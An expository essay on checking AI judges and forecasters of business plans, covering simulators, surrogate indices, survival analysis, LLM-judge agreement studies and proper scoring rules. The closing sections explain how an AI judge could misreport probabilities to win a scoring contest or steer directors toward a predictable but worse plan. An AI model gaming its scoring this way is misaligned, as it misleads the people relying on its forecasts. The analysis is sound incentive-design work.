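A simulator that reproduces ordinary operations can still be wrong about the effect of a change. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three AI models imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate attitudes. On a 100-point scale, the simulated answers missed the real ones by 24 to 26 points, about the same as the predictions of standard statistical models, which missed by 23 to 24. But the AI models' estimates of how much each message in the experiment changed people's answers were off by about nine points, twice the statistical models' error.

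Li and Ji then chose the instructions that made the simulated answers most realistic, judging realism only on people who had seen no message. Those instructions made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. All three models were small and are now old, so the size of the errors may not apply to current models, but the problem with this method of checking remains. *RehearsalBench*'s match with old call records is a check of this kind and provides no evidence about voice agents.

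Experiments with known results allow a direct check. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to predict the results, which came out after the models' cutoffs. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The line of best fit between forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal, so the model did not generally exaggerate as much as *RehearsalBench*'s voice agent did.

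Five of the six models also estimated their uncertainty realistically, with 75% to 83% of results falling inside intervals meant to contain 80%. These forecasts could give the manufacturer a reasonable first estimate for a pricing change or a training scheme that researchers have tried on many people. They are less likely to help with the licence, because each result was an average over many people rather than the outcome for one company. Vivalt also selected studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast.

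### Twelve models and 33 real changes

Siddiqui and Perera also tested whether the models that forecast best in the simulator forecast best in reality. They gave twelve models 33 disguised changes: 16 in software teams adopting AI tools, nine in government call centres, six in randomised workplace trials and two in an American bank. The rank correlation between the models' simulator and real-world results was 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.92. The top of the interval equals the estimate because resampling the 33 changes can hardly raise a correlation already so close to its maximum.

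The simulator's ranking identified the better real-world forecaster in 89% of pairs of models, compared with 67% for a ranking by price. This is useful to a company choosing a model, but a correlation between rankings doesn't show whether the simulated effects are the right size. The rankings could agree perfectly even if every model exaggerated effects fivefold, both in the simulator and in reality.

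Most of the real changes also lack a counterfactual outcome, because only the randomised trials compared people who had the change with people who did not. In the other 27 cases, the models had to forecast the difference between results before and after the change, which includes the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. Siddiqui and Perera had also used the American bank's records to check the simulator, and leaving out that bank's two changes lowers the correlation to 0.73.

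Part of the agreement came from how well models estimated their own uncertainty. The scoring penalised intervals that were too narrow, and models with well-calibrated intervals in the simulator tended to have them on the real changes too. The models' scores on the real changes were close together, and a test of whether they differed at all gave p = 0.07. Afterflow has published the results but keeps the simulator, the scoring code and the real cases private, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. Nobody has yet carried out the recommended plans in a working call centre, which Siddiqui and Perera say is needed to establish the plans' value.

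If the manufacturer simulated its plant and its licence in 2027, the result would depend mainly on how much demand it assumed, which is what the debaters disagreed about. It would do better to repeat the simulation in 2032, when it can enter the actual size of the market. It would still have to guess how well the licensee would have sold the product.

### Mergers, Brexit and war plans

Nobody can randomise a merger, a national strategy or a war. If another company bid for the same target, evaluators can compare the buyer with the losing bidder, though the comparison is rough when there is only one. Otherwise, economists can simulate a merger's effect on prices. Björnerstedt and Verboven (2016), in *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, compared simulated price changes with the actual changes after a merger of Swedish painkiller makers. The merging companies raised their prices by 40%, which the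 simulations predicted correctly or somewhat underestimated. However, the simulations wrongly predicted that the smaller company would raise its prices more than the larger one, and they underestimated how much competitors would raise theirs.

Economists have studied Britain's 2016 decision to leave the European Union more closely than most one-off strategies. One of their main tools is the synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries chosen to match Britain's path before the decision. The same method would work for the plant. If one competitor that licensed its design added $9 million to its profit and another added $14 million, weights of 60% and 40% give an estimate of $11 million for the licence. Reversing the weights gives $12 million. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) describes when the method gives reliable estimates and when it may fail. The weighted average has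 to track the company closely before the decision, and nothing else important should happen afterwards to only the company or only its competitors.

*The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) estimates, from comparisons between countries and a survey of companies, that leaving the EU had reduced Britain's GDP by 6% to 8% by the end of 2025. An article published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, explains that the comparison used 33 advanced economies and averaged five ways of weighting them, including a synthetic control. All five led to similar conclusions.

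In Federal Trust's *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), Britain shows no loss compared with France and Germany, or with the G7 average, because those economies also grew slowly after 2016. Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, objects that many of the 33 economies in the NBER study have little in common with Britain. Jessop also doubts that Britain, which has grown by about 12% since 2016, would otherwise have grown by another 8%, because that would have put it ahead of every G7 country except the United States. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because the 12% includes population growth and the study compares output per person. But more data on Britain will not settle which countries belong in the comparison.

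The choice of comparison also affects which forecasts look accurate. Bloom and colleagues conclude that forecasts from the time of the referendum were fairly accurate at first but underestimated the damage over a decade. If France and Germany are the right comparison, the same forecasts were too gloomy. A judge's 2016 verdict on Brexit would therefore score well or badly depending on which comparison was used, and economists still disagree about that.

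A company can limit this problem by naming its comparison companies in the decision-time record, before anyone knows how they will do. In 2032 it should report a range for the licence instead of a single figure. If the plant adds $14 million and reasonable estimates for the licence run from $7 million to $11 million, the result supports the verdict. If the estimates run from $7 million to $18 million, the result is inconclusive.

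For a war plan, the range will nearly always be too wide. Each war differs from earlier ones in its terrain, weapons and allies, and leaders who attacked in the past generally did so because they expected to win. A simulation depends on assumptions about how the enemy would have responded to the rejected plan. Economists underestimated competitors' responses even in the painkiller market, where companies were not trying to hide what they would do.

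## Scoring before the final results arrive

Lotteries and comparison companies provide evidence only after plans have results, and the manufacturer's plant will not have its result until 2032. If the board wants to debate another expansion in 2029, it must decide whether to trust the same judge without knowing how the first verdict turned out. It can use other evidence until then, but each kind measures something different from the final profit.

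| Evidence | What it measures | When the manufacturer could have it |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's early results | Progress towards the profit target | 2029 to 2031 |
| Other plans that have already finished | How the quickest plans ended | As each one finishes |
| Forecasts from a second group | Whether other informed people reach the same answer | Within weeks |
| AI grades for the reasoning | Whether AI judges think the argument meets a written standard | The same day |

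### Early results in place of late ones

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a final outcome that has not yet arrived. Cancer researchers, for example, measure tumour size instead of waiting to see how long patients live. The manufacturer could use the share of the plant's capacity that customers have filled by the end of 2029, if it named that milestone in the decision-time record. It would then have to decide how much profit to expect in 2031 if the plant is well filled in 2029.

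Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, estimate this from data. Their method combines two sets of cases. One is an experiment in which researchers know who received a treatment and how they did early on, but not the final outcome. The other is a set of older cases with both early results and final outcomes. From the older cases, researchers estimate

index(S, X) = the average final outcome for cases with early results S and background X.

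They calculate this index for everyone in the experiment and estimate the treatment's long-term effect as the difference between the treated and untreated averages. Suppose that in older plants, each extra percentage point of capacity filled in the first six months went with $0.2 million more annual profit two years later. A change that fills ten more percentage points of capacity then raises the index by $2 million.

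The main assumption, called surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early results, so two people with the same background and early results have the same prospects whether or not they were treated. The method also assumes that treatment was as good as random among people with the same background, and that early results predict final outcomes the same way in both sets of cases.

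Surrogacy is unlikely to hold between a plant and a licence. If both bring in the same revenue in 2029, the plant may still earn more in 2031, because in 2029 it was just starting up while the royalties had already peaked. The manufacturer would do better to compare its plant with earlier plants. Even then, the index estimates only the plant's later results, because the rejected licence has no early results to put into it.

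### The test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work in the late 1980s. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict this figure from the early ones, using 13,725 people in three other parts of the state as the older cases.

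| Quarters of early results | Effect on employment so far (points) | Surrogate index's estimate of the nine-year effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The Riverside programme encouraged people to take any job they could find, which produced a large early gain in employment that later faded. Anyone who assumed that the gain from the first six quarters would continue would have estimated nearly twice the true effect. The index came within 0.3 points of the true effect because early employment had only partly predicted later employment in the other three places.

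The researchers could check the assumptions because they had the nine-year results. Given six quarters of early results, knowing who was treated no longer helped predict the final outcome, as surrogacy requires. The assumption that the two sets of cases were comparable failed its test, although the estimate was still close. Someone with only the first six quarters could not have tested surrogacy. Without that assumption, the data were compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. They also would not have known to wait six quarters, and stopping at three would have given an estimate of only 4.2 points.

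Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. This suits job training, which governments have tried many times, better than it suits building a second plant. A manufacturer that has built four plants has too few cases to estimate its own index and would have to use one from other companies.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found similar results in a business application. With only one month of data, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing whom to target by maximising revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

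### How a milestone can mislead

Suppose the manufacturer finds that its judge's confidence in a plan has a correlation of 0.5 with the milestone, and that the milestone has a correlation of 0.5 with final profit. It is tempting to conclude that the judge can predict profit. If the two known correlations are a and b, however, the third can lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

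Here the correlation between the judge's scores and profit could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1 (0.25 ± 0.75). At 1, the judge predicts profit perfectly and the milestone is just a noisy measure of profit. At −0.5, the judge may favour plans with heavy launch discounts, which fill the plant early and reduce its later profit. If surrogacy holds and the relationships are linear, the correlation is exactly 0.25. Without those assumptions, the company can be certain that the correlation is positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1. If a and b were both 0.8, for example, it would be between 0.28 and 1.

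Milestones are attractive partly because testing the judge against them takes fewer plans. With the usual one-sided 5% test and 80% power, detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 24 plans, while detecting one of 0.25 takes about 98. The company would therefore have good evidence that its judge can predict milestones long before it knew whether it can predict profits.

Online platforms have a lot of experience with this problem because they run thousands of short experiments but care about long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. In one example, Facebook removed some of the quality rules from its ranking of posts for a random group of users. The rules against clickbait and pages full of advertisements had the biggest effect. After a month, users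 in this group were more active than other users by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was higher than the comparison group's after three months.

Most participants thought such reversals were rare. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The simplest surrogate, an early reading of the final measure itself, was often hard to beat. This is encouraging for small product changes, but two months is much shorter than five years. The participants also said early readings can fail for new products and radical changes, which are closer to a second plant than small product changes are.

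A hidden cause can also make a surrogate look better than it is. A strong sales team might both fill a plant early and keep it profitable later, so the two would be correlated in past records even if filling it early did nothing for later profit. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, estimates from ordinary records were often wrong about the long-term effect of advertising, and sometimes had the wrong sign.

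A surrogate can stop predicting the final outcome once people start aiming for it. One workshop participant described a platform where engagement after 7 days had predicted engagement after 60. A team could raise the 7-day figure by sending users a notification every 7 days, without making them more likely to stay. The plant's managers could likewise meet a 2029 milestone by accepting unprofitable orders. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments can show whether a surrogate works.

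### Plans that have not finished

By 2030 the manufacturer may have a dozen verdicts, with some plans finished and others still running. If it scores only the finished ones, the score will be skewed toward whichever comes sooner, success or failure. Suppose a judge approves 100 plans. Of these, 60 will reach a five-year target and 40 will fail, including 20 that close within two years. After two years the only finished plans are those 20, so the judge appears to have been wrong every time.

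The bias goes the other way for start-ups scored by fundraising. A new round of investment happens on a known date, while a struggling company may carry on for years without officially failing. A judge who favours plans that pay off quickly will therefore look better than an equally skilled judge who favours slow ones.

Long-term forecasting has the same problem on a larger scale. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked forecasters about dangers to humanity as far ahead as 2100. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, when the organisers reported on accuracy they had outcomes for only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all of them short-term. Forecasters who did well on those 38 may not do as well on the other 134.

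Results can also determine which cases people keep watching. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms usually stop experiments with very large effects, and stop obviously harmful ones especially quickly. The long-running experiments that remain give more evidence about good changes than about bad ones, so they are a poor test of whether a bad change would show up in a surrogate.

The simplest remedy is to score every plan from 2027 in 2032, regardless of when it ended. This is fair but slow. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, includes unfinished cases, which statisticians call censored, for as long as anyone has observed them. Suppose a group of companies has opened 40 plants at different times and wants to know how many stay open for three years.

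| Year of operation | Plants observed from the start of the year | Closed during the year | Stayed open | Open, but too new for further data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 | 90% | 6 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 90% | 9 |
| 3 | 18 | 3 | 83% | – |

Multiplying the yearly rates gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.833, a 67.5% chance of staying open for three years, which statisticians call the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Simply counting ten closures among 40 plants would give 75%, because it treats plants with only one or two years of data as if they had lasted three. To test a judge, the companies could calculate the Kaplan–Meier estimate separately for the plants the judge was confident about and those it doubted. If the judge has skill, a larger share of the first group should stay open.

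The method assumes that plants drop out of the data for reasons unrelated to their prospects. This is true if the plants are simply new, but not if managers stop reporting on plants that are doing badly or buyers take over the best ones.

When a plan can end in either success or failure, the analysis also has to treat failure as final. Suppose 40 of 100 plants close in the first year, and 30 of the remaining 60 reach their target in the second. The two-year success rate is 30%. An analyst who treated the closed plants as unfinished would calculate 30/60, or 50%, as if they might still have succeeded. Survival analysis also can't estimate results beyond the age of the oldest case from the data alone. If no plant has run for more than three years, there are no data on the fifth year.

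### Predicting what other forecasters will say

When no result is available, the manufacturer could check whether other careful people agree with the judge. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters for this kind of agreement. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two groups that cannot communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes.

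If forecasters expect the other group to look hard for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same. But everyone could also earn the full prize by giving the same lazy answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who must estimate pandemic deaths over the next century. They win if they all say zero, or if they all build a serious model and say 500 million. If two of them know that the third always does the serious work, their only winning strategy is to do it too. The method therefore relies on forecasters believing that others are making an effort. A forecaster who finds obscure evidence also has a reason to ignore it, unless the other group is likely to find it too.

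In the first experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers told one group that they would score its forecasts against the results, a second that they would score them against the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), and a third that accuracy would not affect its pay. On a scale where lower is better, the groups' median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. The group scored against the panel was about as accurate as the group scored against the results, although it did slightly worse on a second measure that covered the forecasters' whole range of estimates.

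Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this differs from the method's central idea, in which two groups predict each other. The participants were trying to match experts whose incentive was to be right about the world. Two groups with only each other to match might behave differently. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them, found the evidence for these methods sparse and generally weak, and does not yet recommend using them in business or policy.

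In the second experiment, two teams did predict each other's estimates. In the summer of 2020, about two dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The two teams' rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. The policies' effects could not be observed, but the forecasters also predicted total American COVID-19 deaths for 2020 with no change in policy. Their combined median was 280,000, and the actual figure was about 379,000.

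A simple model shows why the agreement gave no warning of this. Suppose each team's forecast is

forecast = truth + shared error + the team's own error.

Subtracting one team's forecast from the other's cancels both the truth and any error the teams share. The difference reflects only their separate errors, so a shared error of 100,000 deaths would not change it. The forecasters had drawn on the same published models and news, so they could easily have made the same mistake. Neither the error in the total nor the correlation of 0.83 is enough to establish whether their ranking of policies was right.

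*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) reduces the problem by scoring forecasters against someone with more information. The manufacturer could ask a new panel to assess the 2027 choice in 2029, using two years of data on orders and costs. That would catch errors that the new evidence exposes, but not a mistaken assumption about 2031 that the judge and the panel share.

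### ValueBlindBench: do AI judges agree about reasoning?

AI judges could grade the reasoning behind a plan on the day of the decision. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tests whether such grades are consistent enough to use before investment returns exist. Four AI models made 1,000 trading decisions in five kinds of market, based on an hour of cryptocurrency prices, and explained each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The researchers added 100 test explanations of their own and had Claude grade everything three times, for a total of 5,500 judge calls.

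They measured agreement between judges with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement. Before scoring, they decided that a kappa of at least 0.4 would justify publishing a result and that one below 0.2 would rule it out. Overall agreement was 0.72, but it was only 0.20 on awareness of constraints (whether the explanation respected limits on cash and borrowing). All three judges ranked Claude's explanations first, but they disagreed about the order of the other models.

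The written standard for constraints was vague. When the researchers revised it to require explicit arithmetic and had GPT-5.5 regrade 120 explanations, Qwen3 replaced Claude in first place on that criterion. A company that asks judges whether a plan "considers the risks" can expect its rankings to depend on the wording in a similar way.

A more serious problem was that the judges could hardly tell short correct explanations from long, confident, wrong ones. The 100 test explanations were split evenly between the two kinds. The wrong ones averaged 1.44, and the correct ones, which were no longer than about 60 words, averaged 1.54. That was 2.81 points below the 4.35 average for ordinary explanations.

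Chang and colleagues attribute the penalty to a threshold at about 60 words, but their other results do not fit this. Gemini wrote 84% of its ordinary explanations below that length, and its average grade was within 0.02 points of those for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3, which rarely or never wrote explanations that short. If shortness alone lowered grades by 2.81 points, Gemini's average would have been more than two points lower. The test explanations also avoided hedging, but handling of uncertainty was only one of six equally weighted criteria and could lower their grades by at most 0.67 points. Whatever the cause, a judge may rule against a debater who makes the better argument in only two sentences.

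*ValueBlindBench* did not compare grades with returns, so it cannot show whether better-graded decisions made more money. Its three authors all work for the company Blossom AI. They say the research is not affiliated with any commercial product, but they recommend this kind of test for procurement and for reviews before an AI system goes into use, so outside replication would be valuable.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

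Two judges that always recommend expansion will agree every time, even if expansion is the sounder plan only half the time, so the manufacturer can't use agreement to certify good judges. It can use disagreement to reject unreliable ones. If two judges choose different plans in 30% of cases, one of them must be wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 15%.

AI judges often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula for effective sample size, the three are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. On a second set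 of questions, about safety, the judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would almost never have happened. A unanimous panel can therefore be wrong far more often than expected for its size.

The debaters may also share the judge's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how AI judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same error. This inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's provider. If the judge and both debaters overestimate how fast a market will grow, neither debater will challenge the figure, and the judge will not notice that neither did.

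Using models from different companies does not solve this, since the three judges in Hossain and colleagues' comparison each came from a different company. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the number of effective judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority was right less often than that of the three leading judges alone (91.5% versus 93.3%). Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples before relying on a panel. For debates over plans, those examples must come from plans whose outcomes are known.

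## Scoring forecasts taken from the debate

Few of the manufacturer's own plans will have final results before 2032. But a debate over a second plant contains dozens of smaller predictions, about permits, orders, prices and competitors, and many of them will prove right or wrong within a year or two. If the judge puts a probability on each prediction, the company can score the judge the way forecasting tournaments score their entrants. The company must then decide how far skill at predicting such events carries over to choosing a plan.

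### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Entrants in a forecasting tournament answer many questions with probabilities, and each question has a deadline and a rule for settling it. Suppose the judge answers three such questions, giving a 95% chance that the company's building permit arrives on time, 65% that orders across the industry grow by at least 10%, and 30% that a rival announces a new factory. The first two events happen and the third does not. The squared errors are (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 and (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09, and their average, 0.072, is the judge's Brier score.

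The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a judge who wants the best expected score should report what it believes. If the judge believes an event has probability q and reports p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second is the penalty for reporting anything other than q. A judge that believes the event is 60% likely expects a score of 0.24 if it reports 60% and 0.33 if it reports 90%. If the company scored the absolute difference between forecast and result without squaring it, the same judge would expect 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for reporting 100%, so it could improve its expected score by exaggerating.

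A rule can also be proper without giving experts a reason to be honest. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of paying every expert $5 whatever happens. This rule is proper because no lie earns more than the truth, but every forecast earns the same amount. A strictly proper rule, such as the Brier score, gives the honest forecast a better expected score than any other forecast.

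Even a strictly proper scoring rule can reward judges for misreporting their beliefs when they compete for the best score. Suppose two judges both believe that an event has a 60% chance, and a company will keep whichever scores better. If both report 60%, they tie. If one reports 62% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, so it believes it has a 60% chance of winning. A company that tests several AI models and keeps only the top scorer creates this incentive.

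Calibration measures something narrower than the Brier score. If the judge gives 20 events a 70% chance and 14 of them happen, its forecasts are calibrated at that level. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is also calibrated if half of them happen, but gets a poor Brier score of 0.25. One who gives every event either a 90% or a 10% chance, and is right nine times in ten, is equally well calibrated and scores 0.09.

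To measure calibration, Wang and colleagues sorted forecasts into ten bands of probability. They averaged the gap between the mean forecast in each band and the share of events that happened, giving more weight to bands with more forecasts. The average gap was 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra, although their accuracy scores were within one point of each other on a 100-point scale. This difference in calibration matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to calculate a plan's expected value. In the RouteCast example, raising the chance of filling the second plant from 75% to 85% would add about $6.5 million to that value.

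### How well people and models forecast

In the best-known tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, had several teams forecast world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and gave the top 2% the title of superforecaster. As a group, the superforecasters stayed ahead in later years instead of falling back towards the average, as lucky guessers would have. A short training course made volunteers more accurate in the project's randomised trials. So did working in teams, according to *Not So Fast*, a 2026 article from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project.

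The volunteers saw their scores as questions came due, but the trials varied training and teamwork, not feedback, so they do not show how much the scores helped. Frequent updating was associated with accuracy. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) cites a decade of research in which expert forecasters became more accurate by repeatedly revising their forecasts.

AI systems have caught up with superforecasters on some tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses dataset questions, which concern published figures such as share prices, and market questions, which come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. The gap was 0.017 a few months later, when the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the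 Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Three months earlier, superforecasters had still led on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where higher is better, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

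Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that the human scores date from 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. They also answered different questions than the latest models did, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The institute agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

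Metaculus has newer human forecasts. Each season it compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but wrote a year earlier that models could not compete with the best people.

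These results would mean less if the models were copying market prices. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current price with each market question. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August 2026 scored worse than the price. None clearly beat the price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The manufacturer's judge will have no price to copy, so better evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who blocked pages from prediction markets. On 54 questions linked to Polymarket, their leading agents still did about as well as the market when they could search for other evidence, but every model did worse than the market without searching.

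Assigning a probability to an event is easier than thinking of the event. Goel and colleagues asked agents about 330 events from early 2026 without listing the possible answers. GPT-5.5, the best agent they tested, put the right answer first 25% of the time. It gave 27.4% of its wrong final answers a probability of at least 50%. Newer models may do better, but a judge working alone could overlook the event that decides whether a plan succeeds. Two debaters looking for weaknesses in each other's plans can help by proposing such events.

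### From a debate to a list of questions

After the exchange over the plant and the licence, the company asks each debater to name events that the two sides would forecast differently, with a deadline, a source and a probability for each. It keeps the questions on which the debaters are far apart. If one says 80%, the other says 30%, and 80% is the correct probability, the second debater's expected Brier score is worse by (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25. If they say 60% and 50%, and 60% is correct, the difference is only 0.01, and the company would need many questions to learn anything. A debater can avoid the test by moving its probability towards its opponent's, but it then concedes the point in front of the judge.

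Writing the questions need not take people much time. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them several months later. Questions about a company's private affairs would need someone with access to its records.

The judge then gives a probability for each event under each plan. With invented figures, the list might look like this.

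| Event | Deadline | If the company builds | If it licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building permit arrives | 31 December 2027 | 95% | – |
| The licensee sells its first unit | 30 June 2028 | – | 80% |
| A rival announces a new factory for the same product | 31 December 2028 | 30% | 50% |
| Industry orders for 2028 are at least 10% above those for 2026 | 31 March 2029 | 65% | 65% |
| The plant makes its first saleable product | 30 June 2029 | 81% | – |
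| Royalties for 2029 reach $5 million | 31 March 2030 | – | 55% |
| The plan reaches its profit target | 30 April 2032 | 60% | 45% |

The list contains nine forecasts, because the one about industry orders is the same under both plans and is counted once. When the company builds the plant, the four forecasts that depend on licensing become void. Five remain, and four of those come due by mid-2029. Suppose the first three turn out as in the earlier calculation, but the plant opens late. The late opening adds a squared error of 0.81² = 0.656 and raises the judge's average from 0.072 to 0.218. Because this one outcome accounts for three quarters of the total squared error, the company should not read much into the score of a single plan.

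The void forecasts leave a larger gap in the scoring, because a judge who badly underestimated the licence can still earn an excellent score on the plant. The company could compare the void forecasts with another panel's, as in reciprocal scoring, but that would measure agreement between the panels rather than accuracy.

A poorly worded conditional forecast can also mislead, because it may reflect what caused a choice as well as the choice's effects. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives the example of a party that may win an election because the economy is already bad. A forecaster could then correctly predict a bad economy if that party wins, although the party did nothing to cause it. Similarly, if the directors will build only after seeing strong orders, a forecast of high profits "if the company builds" partly reflects those orders. The condition should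 therefore be that the board decides to build on 1 March 2027, using the evidence already in the decision-time record.

Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could separate cause from coincidence by forecasting many combinations of background conditions, but says no study has shown how well this works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the idea in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game and change one decision. About a year earlier, the institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. ForecastBench's parity result is therefore weak evidence about how well an AI judge would fill in the table.

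### When the forecaster influences the choice

A forecaster in an ordinary tournament cannot change the events, but the judge in a debate can decide which plan the company carries out. Suppose in another debate the judge believes that plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has a 5% chance. With honest forecasts, its expected Brier scores are

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 if the company chooses A,

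0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475 if the company chooses B.

If the directors follow the higher forecast, the judge can report 5% for B and 4% for A. The directors then choose B, which cuts the company's chance of success from 60% to 5%. The judge receives a better expected score, and nobody scores the false forecast for A. The incentive favours predictable plans, and a plan that is almost sure to fail is as predictable as one that is almost sure to succeed. Postponing the forecasts until after the choice would not help, because a judge who knew they were coming would still prefer the predictable plan.

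The same problem arises in decision markets. In the version economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, each option has its own market, and the organiser cancels the markets for the rejected options. Experts earn money by improving on the previous forecast, so they can no longer score well just by answering an easy question, but they can still profit by using their forecasts to influence which option is chosen.

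Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for wind has not improved. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance at all, the company chooses solar, the worse option, and the expert earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

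Othman and Sandholm, who first formalised the problem, proved that no scoring rule can make honest forecasting every expert's best strategy in such a market if the organiser always takes the option with the best forecast. In 2011, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, generalised this result by proving that honest forecasting requires a lottery among all the options. Without one, two experts might disagree only about an option that the organiser will certainly not take. No outcome could then show whose forecast was better, so each expert would expect the same score from submitting either forecast. A rule therefore cannot give both of them a reason to prefer their own.

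With a lottery and inverse-probability weighting, the judge in the example no longer gains by steering. Suppose the favoured plan has a 90% chance and the other plan 10%. The judge's expected total is

0.9 × (0.24/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475/0.1) = 0.2875

if it steers towards A. Swapping the two chances gives the same total. Chen and colleagues also show that the organiser's possible loss has no upper limit if the chance of any option can come arbitrarily close to zero.

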